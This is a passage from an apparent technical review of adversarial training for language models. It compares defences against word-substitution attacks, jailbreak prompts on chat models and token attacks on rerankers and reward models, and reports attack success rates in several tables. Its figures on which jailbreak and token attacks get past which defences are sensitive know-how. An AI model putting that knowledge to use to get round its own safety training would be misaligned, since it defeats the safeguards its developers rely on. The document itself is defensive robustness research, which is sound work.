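| Back-translation | 56.5% / 41.6% | 84.96% / 93.44% | 211 |
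| Words, altered by A2T | 56.1% / 59.5% | 83.58% / 92.59% | 1,601 |
| Words, altered by BERT-ATTACK | 56.1% / 52.6% | 84.61% / 92.63% | 1,495 |
| Embeddings, altered by PGD | 60.5% / 66.2% | 86.59% / 93.80% | 158 |
| Embeddings, with a smoothness penalty | 61.5% / 71.4% | 86.49% / 93.24% | 163 |

(A2T uses gradients to decide which word to replace with a synonym. The smoothness penalty resembles SMART's.)

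Embedding-space training improved clean accuracy in three of the four cases but did little to improve robustness. It made models more vulnerable to TextFooler, whose success rate on IMDB rose from 80.6% to 94.7% with the PGD version. Training on altered words made the models harder to fool on average, but on IMDB it took about 19 times as long as ordinary training, and it reduced accuracy by roughly a point. Back-translation, which involves no attack, gave the best protection on long reviews.

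The PGD-trained model did much better against A2T, which succeeded on 20.9% of short reviews, compared with 33.8% against the ordinary model. The training may have made the model more robust to A2T's synonyms, which are chosen fairly carefully. But A2T, unlike TextFooler, uses gradients to choose which words to replace, so the training may only have made the gradients less useful for finding those words. An attack that tried every position would distinguish the two explanations.

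The maximum size of the perturbation, its radius, also matters. Altinisik and colleagues set it to 0.003, which is almost certainly too small to reach another word. They cite a 2021 comparison by Zongyi Li and colleagues in which FreeLB defended better against word substitution when the perturbation had no limit. Altinisik and colleagues' poor result may therefore apply more to small radii than to embedding-space training in general.

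They suggest that training on altered words lowers accuracy because some substitutions change the meaning while the training label stays the same. This problem would be worse in NLI, where a single substitution is more likely to change the correct label. Training on altered words would require checking that the original label is still correct. Very small embedding changes avoid this problem because they don't turn one word into another.

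### A theory in favour of larger radii

Developers of chat models use embedding-space training, under the name continuous adversarial training, to defend against jailbreak prompts, which are inputs meant to get harmful answers from a model trained to refuse. They search for the embedding change that makes a harmful answer most likely, then train the model to prefer a safe answer despite that change. They also train it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

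Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why training on perturbed embeddings should protect a model against attacks made in text. They study a transformer with one attention layer, no softmax and a trainable embedding matrix $W^E$. Its prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem, followed by a query whose answer it must predict. During training, an attacker can move the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last $M$ examples themselves, each by up to $\rho$, before the model embeds them.

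The exact training problem is too hard to solve, so they minimise an upper bound on its loss. For the resulting model, they prove that the error under attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1).$$

Here $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ are the singular values of $W^E$, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. If the singular values are 1 and 2, the sum is 17, and the fraction, ignoring the factor for the attack, is 17 when $\epsilon = 0$, 8.5 when $\epsilon = 1$ and 1 when $\epsilon = 2$. So a larger radius in embedding space lowers the bound on error from attacks on the inputs.

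The simplest case of their solution shows what the model gives up in exchange. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, a very long prompt and an embedding that multiplies by $s$, the trained model predicts

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \epsilon^2} \times \text{the correct answer}.$$

With $\epsilon = s$, the model predicts half the correct value even without an attack, and changed examples influence it half as much. A model that always answered zero would be impossible to attack but useless, and the constant term in the bound allows such a model. In this setting, the theory therefore reproduces the trade-off between accuracy and robustness known from image classifiers.

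Its relevance to text is less certain. Fu and Wang point out that a real embedding lookup is also a matrix multiplication if each token is a list of zeros with a single 1. Swapping one token for another then moves the input a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, which a large enough $\rho$ would cover. But their proof assumes normally distributed inputs, and a falling upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error falls.

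### Tests on chat models

Since both very large and very small singular values weaken the bound, Fu and Wang add a penalty on their spread to the training loss:

$$\beta \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average singular value. Singular values of 1, 2 and 3 give a penalty of $2\beta$, while three equal values give zero.

They tried continuous training with and without this regulariser on six chat models. For each model, the table shows the attack success rate averaged over six published jailbreak attacks, then a usefulness score. The score is how often a judging model chose the chat model's answers over those of an older reference model, corrected for answer length.

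| Model | Original | Continuous training | With the regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% / 76.9 | 7.6% / 36.7 | 10.9% / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% / 91.0 | 4.9% / 15.8 | 5.8% / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% / 86.7 | 12.4% / 67.5 | 5.7% / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% / 86.0 | 2.1% / 45.7 | 2.5% / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% / 91.1 | 12.5% / 77.1 | 9.0% / 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% / 64.0 | 6.1% / 41.8 | 6.3% / 40.4 |

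Continuous training made all six models harder to attack through text, a much better result than the one for film reviews, though the task, models, attacks and radius all differ. The training also made every model less useful, and Mistral's score fell by 75 points. FreeLB teaches a classifier to keep its existing answer, while continuous training changes how a model responds to a class of requests. That change may spread to harmless requests, which could explain why continuous training hurt ordinary performance while FreeLB improved it.

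The regulariser's benefits varied by model. Vicuna became far more useful but slightly less protected, while Llama-2 became better protected and lost little usefulness. Gemma did slightly worse on both measures. Llama-3.1 also became slightly less protected, and its usefulness fell by 16 points.

Even the good cases don't show that the regulariser itself helped. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 without the regulariser and 0.1 with it, and the lower weight alone could have made Vicuna more useful. They later varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1.0 on two models and were surprised by how little it mattered, but they report no run with $\beta = 0$ and the lower weight. The main experiments also kept the radius at 0.05, so they don't test the theory's central prediction about larger radii.

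### Does the training have to match the attack?

The closest recent evidence for a classifier such as RoBERTa comes from models that score text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied search models and the reward models used to rate chatbot answers. One type of search model, the reranker, processes a query and a passage together, much as an NLI model processes a premise and hypothesis. An attack that swaps tokens in an irrelevant passage succeeds if the passage rises to first place, while an attack that inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage succeeds if the passage's score rises at all.

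A study of rerankers compared training with one-step PGD on the embeddings, training on tokens swapped by HotFlip, training on inserted text, and training that combined several methods. The edit counts are averages, with each failed attack counted as 512 edits.

| Training | HotFlip swaps: success (edits) | Swaps proposed by a language model: success (edits) | Inserted sentence: success | Average search quality |
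|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| PGD on embeddings | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| HotFlip swaps | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Inserted text | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.20% | 61.9 |
| Combined | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% | 62.4 |

The PGD-trained model needed somewhat more edits before a HotFlip attack succeeded, but it was barely harder to fool with the other swaps. Its search quality rose slightly. This resembles the film-review results, where ordinary performance improved but protection against word changes was weak. The most effective defences involved training on a similar kind of attack, and training on inserted text made rerankers slightly easier to fool with swapped tokens.

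The success rates are high partly because the attack allows up to 512 rounds of edits and doesn't require the passage to keep its meaning. Tamber and colleagues therefore consider the number of edits more informative than the success rate. Combined training gave the broadest protection and also improved search quality. For reward models, it reduced HotFlip's success rate from 95.3% to 64.7%, while their average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

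Training on real token attacks can also work well for ordinary classifiers, and the computation it requires may grow more slowly than model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trains Pythia spam detectors adversarially and measures how much computation, including the search for attacks, it takes to reduce the attack success rate to 10% without changing clean accuracy by more than two points. For a model with $N$ parameters, this amount grows roughly as $N^{0.60}$.

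A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much computation for its defence. The defence took about 0.3% as much computation as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. Spam detection is easier than NLI, because changing a few words rarely turns spam into a legitimate message.

### Worst-case inputs and random weights

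Hardware-aware training also trains a model on disturbances, but it draws them at random and applies them to the weights:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi} \left[ L\left(f_{\theta+\xi}(x), y\right) \right].$$

The random error $\xi$ imitates the chip. For small disturbances, the two objectives are approximately

$$L + \epsilon \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert \quad \text{for adversarial training, and} \quad L + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2} \quad \text{for hardware-aware training,}$$

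where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weight noise. Adversarial training penalises a loss that rises steeply when the input changes. Random noise pushes the loss up and down equally often along a straight slope, so the slope cancels out on average and only the curvature remains. Hardware-aware training can therefore leave a steep slope for an attacker to follow.

The gap between the effects of random and worst-case perturbations grows with the number of dimensions. In the smaller RoBERTa, the embeddings of an 11-token hypothesis contain 8,448 numbers. If the loss changes linearly, a random perturbation typically changes it by only about 1/92 as much as the worst perturbation of the same length, since $\sqrt{8{,}448} \approx 92$. A model could therefore tolerate almost every random perturbation of a given length and still fail on the worst one.

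| | Adversarial training | Hardware-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | pixels, embeddings or words | weights, and sometimes layer outputs |
| Choice | a search for high loss | a random draw |
| Extra cost | several passes per update, or a word search | little beyond ordinary training |
| Intended benefit | resistance to an attacker | accuracy on an imprecise chip |

Random training may still help a little against attackers. Lammie and colleagues found that their retrained image network was harder to fool even in exact software, though its clean accuracy fell by 0.62 points. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that no language model of any size reached the 10% target when trained against RandomToken, a weaker attack. The comparison is indirect because RandomToken changes the input rather than adding noise to the weights.

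A model can be trained on both adversarial perturbations and hardware noise, but the benefits may not combine. Tao and colleagues' adversarially trained networks lost more clean accuracy on simulated analog hardware than ordinary networks did, and the noise that Popovic and colleagues added during adversarial training backfired once the attacker averaged over it.

### Which image findings held?

| Finding for images | Evidence for language models |
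|---|---|
| Training on an attack improves resistance to that attack | Held, for embedding perturbations and for most token attacks |
| Clean accuracy falls | Reversed for most classifiers trained on embeddings; held for BERT trained on altered words and for chat models |
| Training becomes more expensive | Held, especially when the training searches for word changes |
| PGD training protects against the inputs an attacker would really use | Mixed, with large gains for chat models and weak ones for most classifiers |

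The reversal in clean accuracy may come more from how researchers use adversarial training than from language itself. Image researchers usually train at the radius they want to defend, while Zhu and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy. They also say their result is consistent with recent findings in computer vision. Training an image classifier and an NLI model at a range of radii, from barely noticeable to large enough to reach another label, would show whether the two behave differently.

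For NLI, the main question remains open. The FreeLB and SMART experiments measured accuracy on MNLI but did not attack the models trained on it, and the experiments that did attack models used film reviews, spam, search results or chat. None of these experiments ran an adversarially trained transformer on analog hardware. A first test could be to fine-tune RoBERTa on MNLI with ordinary training, FreeLB and hardware-aware training, then attack each of the three models with GBDA and TextFooler, both in exact software and on the simulated chip. The altered pairs would also need to be relabelled by hand, since adversarial training rewards a model for keeping its answer even when the alteration has changed the correct label.
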